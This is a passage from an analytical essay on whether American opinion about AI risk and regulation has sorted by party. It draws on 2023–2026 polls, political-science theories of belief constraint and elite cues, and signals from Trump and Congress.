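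The parties already differed over the environmental effects of technology in general, which concerned 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in YouGov's February and March survey. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports growing concern about the environmental impact of AI, and its headline suggests agreement. Democrats and Republicans may well both object to a nearby data centre, but they still disagree about how much the government should do for the environment.

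Two other September polls found broad support for caution. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Republicans, including leaners, make up about 42% of adults, so even if the 14% who did not support the standards had all been Republicans, about two thirds of Republicans would still have supported them.

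The table below sets out the main party gaps of 2026, with correlations calculated as before.

| Date | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | r | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | 0.24 | YouGov |
| September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | 0.23 | Labow |
| June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | 0.24 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
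| March–April | Support federal blocking of state AI laws | 21% | 43% | 22 | 0.24 | YouGov |
| March–April | AI will reduce the number of American jobs | 72% | 56% | 16 | 0.17 | YouGov |
| June–July | Oppose new data centres in my area | 69% | 54% | 15 | 0.15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| July | AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 | 0.12 | YouGov |
| September | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | 0.08 | *Trump and AI* |
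| March–April | AI should be more regulated | 83% | 77% | 6 | 0.08 | YouGov |
| June–July | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 | 0.05 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| March–April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% | 4 | 0.04 | YouGov |

The widest of these gaps is about the size of the gap on health care costs and far smaller than the 62-point gap on gun laws. Democrats were the more worried or more restrictive party in every row except the one on state laws. In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI, while Democrats were more in favor of regulating it. By 2026, Democrats were both more worried and more in favor of regulation, which makes it easier for AI to become an ordinary party issue.

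### Could something else explain the trend?

Differences between pollsters cannot explain the extinction result, because YouGov asked the question both times. They could explain much of the apparent growth in the gap on pace. They could also explain part of the difference between Wisconsin's two-point gap on risk and YouGov's 24-point gap, since the questions and samples differ, but probably not all 22 points.

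In April 2023, YouGov found that question order and wording had little effect on concern that AI could cause human extinction. In its first poll, of 20,810 adults, the extinction question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which critics suspected had frightened people. YouGov then surveyed another 1,000 people without that introduction. The second poll listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people say first that AI could not end humanity. Concern was 46% in both polls. YouGov compared results for the public as a whole, so the test does not show whether liberals and conservatives now react differently to the same words.

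Concern among liberals could also have risen without anyone becoming more worried, if worried moderates started calling themselves liberal. But many people would have to change labels to explain the whole rise from 42% in 2023 to 61%. For every 100 liberals in 2023, 49 people would have to join the group, all of them concerned, or 31 would have to leave, none of them concerned. If arrivals and departures balanced, 19 concerned people would have to replace 19 unconcerned ones. Relabelling on that scale, and so closely matched to views on AI, is hard to believe, though it might account for a few of the 19 points.

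Age also does not seem to explain the gap, although liberals are younger than conservatives on average. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over were concerned about AI ending humanity. By spring 2026 the figures were 43% and 44%. Since the youngest adults were no longer more concerned than the oldest, liberals' age cannot explain their greater concern unless the pattern changed again by September.

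General unease about AI showed a different trend. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, the same share as in 2023. Over the same period, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Sorting could have produced this pattern, since younger adults lean more towards the Democrats, but so could young people's worries about finding work. The steady total doesn't rule out sorting, because between 2023 and 2025 Pew's total moved by only two points while the parties went from 13 points apart to level.

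The change of president is harder to rule out as an explanation. Daily tracking by the sociologist Jason Jones showed Republican support for developing AI overtaking Democratic support in late 2024, around the time of Trump's re-election. Liberals may have come to see AI as more dangerous because they distrust the people now overseeing it. But if that were the full explanation, conservatives should have become less afraid of AI than they were under Biden, as Republicans became less worried about inflation, and they were still just as afraid of extinction.

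The September polls also came at an unusual time. Leaders of AI companies had called for slower development that month, and Quinnipiac mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents when it introduced its results. Liberals may have reacted more strongly to that news than conservatives did, and their reaction may fade.

Republican opinion was unstable. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) tracks net favourability, the share of people with a favourable view of AI minus the share with an unfavourable one. Among Republicans it was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 at the start of October. Some of that swing is probably sampling error, since party subsamples are small. Still, the wide September gaps on risk and pace appeared in a month when Republicans viewed AI less favourably than usual.

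Net favourability towards AI among all Americans rose by ten points between September and October, from −9 to +1. If Republicans were about 45% of the sample, their 16-point rise accounts for roughly seven of those points, and net favourability among everyone else rose by only about five. On that estimate, the difference between Republicans and the rest of the public grew by about 11 points in a month.

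## Do people pay enough attention to AI to hold settled views?

Low salience could explain the weak link between left-right politics and attitudes to AI risk from 2023 to 2025 even if AI were an ordinary issue, and it probably explains part of it. Few voters put AI among their top concerns, even in 2026, and many are unsure about the details. But their general views are steady enough that polls would have shown a link of ordinary strength.

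### How loosely most opinions fit together

The classic case for doubting that the public holds settled political views is Converse (1964), *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*. Converse used the word *constraint* for how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes a steeply progressive income tax. Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a sample of voters from the same year, using similar questions on seven issues. The table shows the average strength of association, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1 but isn't directly comparable with *r*.

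| Association between | Candidates | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign policy issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign policy issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' views on a domestic issue predicted their views on foreign policy slightly better than voters' views on one domestic issue predicted their views on another.

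Logic explains little about which opinions go together. Converse noted that Americans who wanted more government welfare services were, if anything, keener than others on cutting taxes. He also cited the Shakers, who prized labour-saving devices and invented a prototype of the washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish, another religious group that withdrew from the secular world, would have expected the Shakers to distrust machines. In Converse's account, most people learn which views go together from others who present them as a package. A liberal or a conservative could argue for almost any view of AI, so people will not see one as the natural view for their side until somebody presents it as part of the package.

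Politicians and activists may also need ready-made packages of views. Coppock and Green (2022) found that when members of this political elite changed their minds on one issue, they did not adjust their views on others to match. An experiment suggested that their opinions may line up because people are more likely to scold them for inconsistency. That pressure cannot apply to AI until people agree on which views of it are liberal and which are conservative.

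Converse also asked the same voters the same questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. He estimated from roll-call votes that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have been consistent.

On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, the answers fitted a stark model almost perfectly. Some people never changed their view, and everyone else answered at random. If *s* is the share of people with a fixed view, the share who take the same side twice is:

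s + (1 − s)/2

The second term counts the half of random answerers who will repeat themselves by luck. If this model held for the typical question, 13 in 20 people giving the same answer twice would mean that only 30% of the public had a fixed view, compared with 80% of Congress. The model didn't fit the other questions exactly, and Converse thought that a small third group was genuinely changing its mind. People who had brought up a subject unprompted gave answers on it that were nearly as stable as party identification, which was much steadier than opinion on any issue.

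### From a message to a survey answer

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, the political scientist John Zaller turned ideas like these into a model of how people form opinions. In the model, people receive messages, accept or reject them, and later sample from what they have accepted.

People who are more engaged with an issue receive more messages about it, because they are more likely to come across them and understand them. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the theory, people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only if they have enough background knowledge to notice the conflict. For example, a conservative who hears a Democratic senator warn about AI may dismiss the warning if she recognizes him as a Democrat, but otherwise she may accept it as one more reason to worry.

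Zaller's response axiom, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give it, is that people answer a survey question by averaging over whatever considerations are most accessible at that moment. Something they thought about recently comes to mind more easily, so the same person can give different answers in March and July without having changed her mind. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) treats unstable answers as evidence about how people think, whereas earlier researchers had treated them as error.

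The model predicts that sorting starts among attentive people. In an invented example, half of all messages about AI are warnings from liberal politicians, and half are reassurances from conservative ones. Attentive people accept 90% of the messages from their own side and 20% of those from the other. Warnings then make up 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%, of the messages attentive liberals accept, and 18% of those attentive conservatives accept. If each person answers a pollster based on one accepted message drawn at random, 82% of attentive liberals and 18% of attentive conservatives say they are worried, a gap of 64 points. Inattentive people receive fewer messages and don't notice who sent them, so they accept both kinds equally. Half of the liberals and half of the conservatives among them say they are worried, so there is no gap.

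If a fifth of the public is attentive, the gap for the whole public is about 13 points, which is weak by American standards even though the politicians in the example are almost completely divided. If politicians on both sides instead gave both kinds of message, attentive people would have no reason to filter them by party, and the gap would be zero at every level of attention. A weak link between party and opinion in the whole public could therefore come from inattentive voters or from leaders who send mixed messages. Measuring the gap among attentive people would help show which.

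On familiar issues, the people who pay the most attention are also the most sorted by party. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) examined a 2008 survey of registered voters on eight issues, including taxes, the Iraq war and handguns, and found that views were most consistent with party among the best informed. Among the quarter of voters who knew the most about politics, 73% of those who did not favour higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who favoured them. The two issues have little to do with each other, and Zaller takes the pattern as a sign that many well-informed people are following their side rather than thinking for themselves.

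### How much attention AI gets

Most Americans have heard something about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 43% had heard, read or seen a great deal or a lot about it, and another 34% a moderate amount. Only 5% had heard nothing. The figures had hardly changed since February and March, when 45% had heard a great deal or a lot.

People can hear about AI without thinking through its effects. Annenberg asked what impact AI would have over ten years in thirteen areas, split across two surveys. About 7% were unsure about jobs and 8% about privacy, but 26% were unsure about household utility costs and 30% about American competition with China. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI, a third did not know. Many people seem to have an impression of whether AI is good or bad for things they know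 well, but no view on the trade-offs politicians argue about.

AI also ranks low among the issues people vote on. In December 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT, few of the 1,000 registered voters surveyed for *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) made it a top priority. Most senior congressional staff did not expect this to change by the midterms. In an April survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of them thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues.

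Few voters name AI as their top political issue. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found in May that 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts named AI as the most important issue for Congress. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to say in their own words which one issue they would most like candidates to talk about. Economic issues led with 29%, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

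The economy was still voters' top issue in the autumn. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. On election day in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten voters for all other issues combined.

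These rankings are weaker evidence for the low-salience explanation than they look. In Navigator's battleground survey, the share naming transgender issues as most important rounded to 0%, below even the share for AI, yet Democrats and Republicans are far apart on transgender rights. Opinion on an issue can divide by party even if few people consider it a top priority, as long as people know where their side stands.

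Rankings also understate issues that many people care about but few put first. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which AI data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue.

Voters can also think AI is likely to cause human extinction without making it a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for *The Argument*, an online magazine, in late May and early June. While 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% listed it among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI. That leaves about 2% who did both, so roughly two thirds of those who listed AI did so without thinking extinction likely.

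People who call extinction likely may not really mean it. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Zaller allows for this possibility too, conceding in his 2012 article that his book neglected *latent opinions*, which barely appear in polls but can become important later, and which politicians often follow rather than lead. If worry about AI is a latent opinion, we can infer little from its low rank about how firmly people hold it.

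### Are the attentive more sorted on AI?

The direct test would compare liberals with conservatives at each level of political knowledge. *The RAS Model*, a paper that tests Zaller's theory on Canada's 1988 election, describes the expected result as an interaction between predispositions and awareness, meaning that leanings matter more for people who know more. Annenberg's published tables don't allow this test because they break answers down by party and by use of AI, but not by both at once.

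Using AI is a poor measure of political attention. Among people who had used AI many times in the past month, 65% had heard a great deal or a lot about it, compared with 26% of those who had not used it. Frequent users were also less likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on the country (29%, compared with 54% of non-users). They may know more about AI because they like it.

Two groups likely to be more interested in politics than average offer an indirect test, but their results conflict. Local officials divided early by party over regulating AI, which fits Zaller's prediction, but they could have applied their general views on regulation without any cue from their party about AI. The Toronto participants studied by Mansell and colleagues volunteered for the survey, so they probably follow politics more closely than most people, yet ideology explained almost none of the variance in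 their support for AI. If inattention were the main reason a link between ideology and support is hard to detect, the link should have been clearer in this group, although Canadian politics may have offered fewer cues than American politics.

Democrats pay more attention to AI than Republicans do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 48% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans said they had heard a great deal or a lot about it. This gap may have little to do with AI itself, since Saad found that Democrats considered most issues more important than Republicans did before the midterms.

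A difference in attention could open a small party gap even if nobody took their views from party leaders. Suppose people who have heard a lot about AI are 20 points more likely to worry about it than everyone else, whichever party they support. The 12-point difference in how many Democrats and Republicans have heard a lot would then make Democrats 2.4 points more likely to worry (12% of 20). Unequal attention might account for some of the smallest party gaps of 2026, but not for the 24-point gap on whether AI's risks are very serious.

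### How much could random answers hide?

In Annenberg's panel, 1,241 people answered two surveys about four months apart. Their answers on AI's overall impact on the country correlated at 0.64 between the surveys, and their answers on building data centres nearby correlated at 0.55. These correlations suggest that people were not mostly answering at random, although views had much less time to change in four months than in the two years between Converse's surveys.

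The first figure may slightly overstate how settled people's views are. It covers only 1,089 people, apparently because Annenberg left out anyone who was unsure in either survey, and those people are the most likely to have no settled view. But people were almost as consistent about whether AI would be good for the country as about how often they had used it in the past month. Answers about use correlated at 0.66 between the two surveys, and answers about how much people had heard about AI correlated at 0.56.

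Random error makes correlations look weaker than they are, an effect that statisticians call *attenuation*. Think of each survey answer as a settled view plus a random error. The *reliability* of a question is the share of the variance in answers that comes from settled views. Because the errors are unrelated to ideology, they add to the variance of the answers but not to their covariance with ideology. The correlation therefore shrinks by a predictable amount:

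observed r = true r × √(reliability of AI answers × reliability of ideology)

If nobody's settled view changes between two surveys, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals their reliability, because the settled views are all they have in common. By this measure, Annenberg's two attitude questions have an average reliability of about 0.6. Ideology is steadier, and 0.9 is a reasonable assumption for its reliability. The product of the two reliabilities is 0.54, and its square root is about 0.73.

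In September 2026, when liberals had become more worried about extinction than conservatives, the observed correlation was 0.17. Dividing it by 0.73 gives a true correlation of about 0.23. The same correction raises the 2023 correlation from 0.03 to 0.04.

Converse's model calls for a larger correction because he attributes the noise to a separate group of people who have no view at all. On an evenly split yes/no question, that group adds nothing to the covariance with ideology, and the panel correlation equals the share of people who do have a view. To find the correlation among people with settled views, you divide the observed correlation by 0.6 instead of its square root, and by the square root of 0.9 as before.

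| YouGov's extinction question | Observed r | Corrected for random error | Among people with settled views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (ignoring the sign) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| September 2026 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Noise can therefore weaken a moderate link considerably, but it can't reduce it to near zero. The reliability of 0.6 comes from different questions asked in 2026, and people's views on extinction in 2023 were probably less settled. But even a reliability of 0.3 would raise the 2023 figure only to 0.06. Reliability would have to be about 0.02 for a link of 0.22, Baldassarri and Gelman's average for ideology, to appear as 0.03. At that level, people's answers in one survey would barely predict their answers in the next.

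The average for other issues is also uncorrected, so random answers have shrunk it as well. Noise could explain why AI was less sorted than those issues only if answers about AI were much noisier than answers about them.

The correction could also be too large, because the formula counts real changes of mind as error when they lower the correlation between two surveys. Opposition to local data centres rose between Annenberg's surveys, so some people changed their minds. An equal shift by everyone would have left the correlation unchanged, but some people moved further than others. If the true reliability is 0.8 rather than 0.6, the corrected figure for September 2026 is 0.20 instead of 0.23.

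A third survey would help to separate noise from real change. If people's views are fixed but their answers vary randomly around them, the first survey predicts the third as well as it predicts the second, which is the pattern Converse found. If their views are changing, the first survey predicts the third less well than the second.

### Attention can raise concern on both sides

The main objection to the low-salience explanation is that paying more attention to AI need not divide people by ideology. Liberals and conservatives who start to think about AI may both become more worried.

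Data centres are the clearest example of an AI issue to which people have paid little attention. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that most voters had heard little or nothing about new data centres. When asked about one in their own community, 36% supported it, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure. Republicans supported it by a margin of 15 points, while Democrats opposed it by five. Apart from this modest party difference, the even spread of answers is roughly what one would expect from people who had given the subject little thought.

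Data centres then became a campaign issue, and in Annenberg's surveys opposition rose by similar amounts in both parties. By November, according to CBS News, large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre in their community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, so the issue had some connection to party, but Republican opponents mostly voted for their own party's candidates.

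Zaller's model can explain this. Attentive people filter messages by party only when the messages are linked to a party. Clara Ence Morse, a reporter interviewed for PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, saw no settled Republican or Democratic line on AI policy. Without a party line, a Republican who followed the debate closely had no more reason than a Democrat to dismiss a warning about electricity bills.

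## Have party leaders told their voters what to think about AI?

Until 2026, party leaders gave voters no consistent partisan line on AI, which probably helped keep opinion unsorted. Democrats then began talking about AI more often, and in September President Trump dismissed the danger outright. But other Republicans contradicted him in public, and most Republican voters either didn't know his position or didn't share it.

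### How voters learn their side's position

A politician's cue can sort opinion only if voters hear it, know which side it comes from and like that side enough to follow. The best-known evidence that many do follow is *Follow the Leader?* (2012), by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz. A single poll can't show whether people chose a party for its policies or adopted the policies of a party they already supported. Lenz therefore used panel surveys, which interview the same people several times, from periods when an issue suddenly became prominent.

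In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush wanted to let workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Lenz found that people who learned the candidates' positions tended to adopt the view of the candidate they already preferred. He found little sign that people who already liked the idea moved towards Bush once they learned his position, as they should have if policy drove their votes.

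What the leaders say determines whether this kind of learning produces a party gap. Suppose half of each party's voters are worried about AI, and 30% of them learn their leaders' position and adopt it. If the leaders are evenly split, half of those followers end up worried and half do not, while everyone else keeps their original view.

| What leaders do | Democrats worried | Republicans worried | Party gap |
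|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties warn | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Democrats warn, Republicans reassure | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Democrats warn, Republicans are split | 65% | 50% | 15 |
| Both parties are split | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Voters may be following their leaders even on an unsorted issue, because leaders who agree can change many minds without creating a gap between the parties. If one party warns of a risk and the other is split, only the first party's voters move. YouGov's results on extinction seem to fit this second pattern, since only liberals ended up more concerned than in 2023.

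### Cues from 2023 to 2025

Early signals from Congress were bipartisan. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that government should regulate his industry. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. That September the two senators proposed a licensing system for advanced AI.

Legislators in general seem to have been open to working across party lines on AI. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found broad bipartisan support for early AI policy, even for the more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this partly to a lack of established partisan cues and settled coalitions. Republican local officials were already less keen on regulation than Democratic ones, but few voters learn about AI from local officials.

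Presidents sent more partisan signals. Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, sums up Trump's approach since then as building faster, regulating less and beating China.

Republicans in Congress did not all follow Trump. The House version of his 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, to remove the ban. Anyone who noticed the vote would have seen almost every senator in both parties oppose the ban.

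Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opposed regulation as an obstacle to American dominance in AI, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) counts two failed attempts by Republican leaders to add a ban on state AI laws to bills that Congress had to pass. Trump then signed an order telling his officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

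This dispute may be one of the clearer cases of voters following their leader. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, Republicans were twice as likely as Democrats to support the federal government blocking state AI laws, even though conservatives have traditionally defended the right of states to make their own laws. But Republicans may have preferred whichever option meant less regulation, and without a poll from before the dispute we can't tell whether Trump changed their minds.

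### Mixed signals in 2026

Republicans continued to disagree about how to regulate AI. Early in the year Blackburn released her own large bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, and Representative Jay Obernolte was reportedly discussing a federal framework with the White House, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order that relied on AI developers' voluntary cooperation. Weeks later, 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats told the AI Policy Institute they would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Trump's preference for voluntary measures had evidently not persuaded most Republican voters to oppose a formal review.

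Democratic leaders were no clearer about what they wanted. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders called on AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (2026), Otterbein and Thompson asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they agreed. Only one answered directly, and none backed the proposal. About half did not respond, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom. Hardly any criticized Sanders either, so Democratic voters had no clear party position to follow.

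Candidates from both parties called for pauses on new data centres. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year moratorium, and the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania wanted a pause. The Democratic candidate for governor of Ohio called for a conditional moratorium. Among possible Democratic presidential candidates, only Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna had supported a pause, to varying degrees.

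Trump gave his clearest signals in mid-September. He rejected an AI slowdown two days after Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). The same day he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder, rejecting a moratorium but calling for Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of AI companies to agree on a common approach to safety.

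Other prominent Republicans said nearly the opposite. Rogers, a Trump ally, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development", and Hawley was investigating AI's existential risk. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news network MS NOW they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes others who dismissed the warnings as an attempt to make money.

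Some of the dissent came from people Trump's supporters already trusted. *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, 2026) reports that Bannon, Trump's former strategist, joined Sanders in calling for more oversight. Vice President JD Vance was partly sceptical of AI, and *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) presents his stance as a model for Republicans looking beyond Trump. Musk may have been the most effective dissenter. In October, Navigator Research found that Republicans viewed him favourably by a net 31 points, whereas 83% of Americans did not know who Amodei was. Republicans who wanted to follow a trusted figure could therefore have found one on either side.

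The main AI bills before Congress that month also had sponsors from both parties. The table draws on Solender and Basu.

| Democratic sponsor | Republican sponsor | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal | Josh Hawley | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Ted Lieu | Nathaniel Moran | A "kill switch" in AI systems that a human can activate |
| Lori Trahan | Jay Obernolte | The Frontier Act, a comprehensive regulation bill |
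| Amy Klobuchar | John Thune | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and report them |

Thune was the Republican leader in the Senate, so even the party's leaders took different positions. The strictest proposal, from Sanders and the Democratic representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Basu says Democrats agree that the problem is urgent but disagree about what to do. None of these bills could pass the House before the election, because Johnson had signalled that it would not act on AI before its recess.

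Democrats became more vocal about technology. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report an analysis of nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases connected with 21 possible presidential candidates. Between January and mid-October, mentions of technology nearly quadrupled in the posts and nearly tripled in the releases. But the analysis, which an advocacy group for technology regulation commissioned, counted mentions of technology in general, and many of them concerned data centres or phones in schools. It does not show that Democratic leaders had told voters to fear AI. In late November, Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*, still described the candidates as jockeying for position.

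### Did Republicans know where Trump stood?

The *Trump and AI* poll, conducted on 15 and 16 September, roughly tests whether Republicans had learned Trump's position and adopted it. When asked whether Trump gave priority to innovation or safety in AI, 42% of Republicans chose innovation, 28% chose safety and 30% were unsure. Democrats were more certain, and 63% chose innovation and 3% safety. If the Republicans who chose safety were guessing, and an equal number guessed innovation, only about 14% knew his position. That estimate may be too low, because Trump had just claimed that his administration was keeping AI companies under control, and some Republicans may have believed him.

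Although 42% of Republicans said Trump put innovation ahead of safety, only 18% did so themselves. Even if all of the 18% were among the 42%, more than half of those who attributed this priority to Trump did not share it. One poll can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and "safety" is an easy answer to give. Still, this result is very different from what Lenz found on Social Security.

Trump's later signals did not reach everyone either. At a summit with technology executives, he argued that AI companies should "self-regulate" and signed an order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". In Navigator's survey of 1 to 5 October, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

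### Does either party own the issue?

Political scientists call it *issue ownership* when the public believes one party handles an issue better. If voters can't say which party handles AI better, they have probably not absorbed a clear message from either side. The table shows whom people trusted more, or thought would do a better job, in six polls. The last column is the remainder, except in October, when Navigator gave the figure directly.

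| Date | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or unsure | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 23% | 25% | 52% | Navigator |
| February–March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 61% | NBC News |
| Mid-September 2026 | 40% | 42% | 18% | New York Times/Siena |
| 24–28 September 2026 | 23% | 21% | 56% | AP-NORC |
| Late September 2026 | 42% | 29% | 29% | Quinnipiac |
| 1–5 October 2026 | 32% | 23% | 44% | Navigator |

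The share of respondents who chose neither party depends heavily on the options pollsters offered. Labow reports that 39% in the AP-NORC survey said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. In the NBC News poll, 33% thought both parties were inadequate and another 24% saw little difference between them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, and 13% did.

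Comparing issues within the same poll avoids this problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 16% of voters had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4% to 6% on six other issues. Navigator's 44% for AI compares with 26% for jobs and the economy and 20% for immigration. Voters were less sure about AI than about these other issues with either pollster's wording.

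Democrats may have gained an advantage on AI during September. Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reports that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led in the New York Times/Siena poll, though the lead was within the margin of error. About two weeks later, Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead by 13 points on AI. Democrats led by an average of about seven points across the economy, cost of living and immigration in each poll, so a more Democratic sample would not explain the difference on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also described the party's advantage among likely voters that month as significant.

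However, AP-NORC interviewed people in the same week that Quinnipiac published its results and found a Democratic lead of only two points. Wording may also explain part of Navigator's shift from a two-point Republican lead in December to a nine-point Democratic lead in October. Navigator's October report describes the choice as between Democrats and "Trump and Republicans", while its December report mentions only the parties. Some people who dislike Trump might trust other Republicans on AI. Democrats probably had a small advantage by October, but a large part of the public still preferred neither party on AI.

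### What happens when researchers add a party label?

An experiment could separate the effect of a cue from that of everything else in the news. Researchers would describe the same AI policy to everyone, tell a random half that Trump or the Democrats supported it, and compare the two groups' answers. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI policy, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

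The closest example is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which linked parties to the misuse of AI. Some participants were given information about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, and others about similar uses by Republican candidates. All were then asked whether the development and use of powerful AI should be paused immediately. This tests whether people excuse their own party's conduct, but the information did not cover either party's position on AI.

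In that study, 41% of a group of 1,477 people supported stopping AI, though reading about deception may have raised that figure. The group was made up mostly of people who favoured Republicans, with average ratings of 5.4 out of 7 for Republicans and 2.45 for Democrats, and many of them were willing to support a policy that the party's leaders had not asked for.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) linked ChatGPT to a political party. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view that most economists consider mistaken. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the opposing party's sources and saw a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party.

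Without a warning, people moved 1.20 points towards the economists' view on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning they moved 0.86 points, which is 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. The effects on Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly.

The same warning reduced general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations. A short partisan message can affect how people feel about AI, but the effect was small, and distrusting a chatbot is different from wanting stricter laws. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment that ran from August to November 2026, asked people to reflect on different parts of their identity before judging AI's consequences, but did not name a party that supports a policy.

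### Did the gaps follow the cues?

Voters had partly sorted by party before leaders gave any clear cue about AI. In July 2023, while Democrats and Republicans in Congress were holding joint hearings, the parties' voters were already 30 points apart on federal regulation of AI. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which opinions on AI policy closely followed people's existing political preferences. The lack of cues therefore explains the weak link between party and worry about AI better than it explains opinion on regulation.

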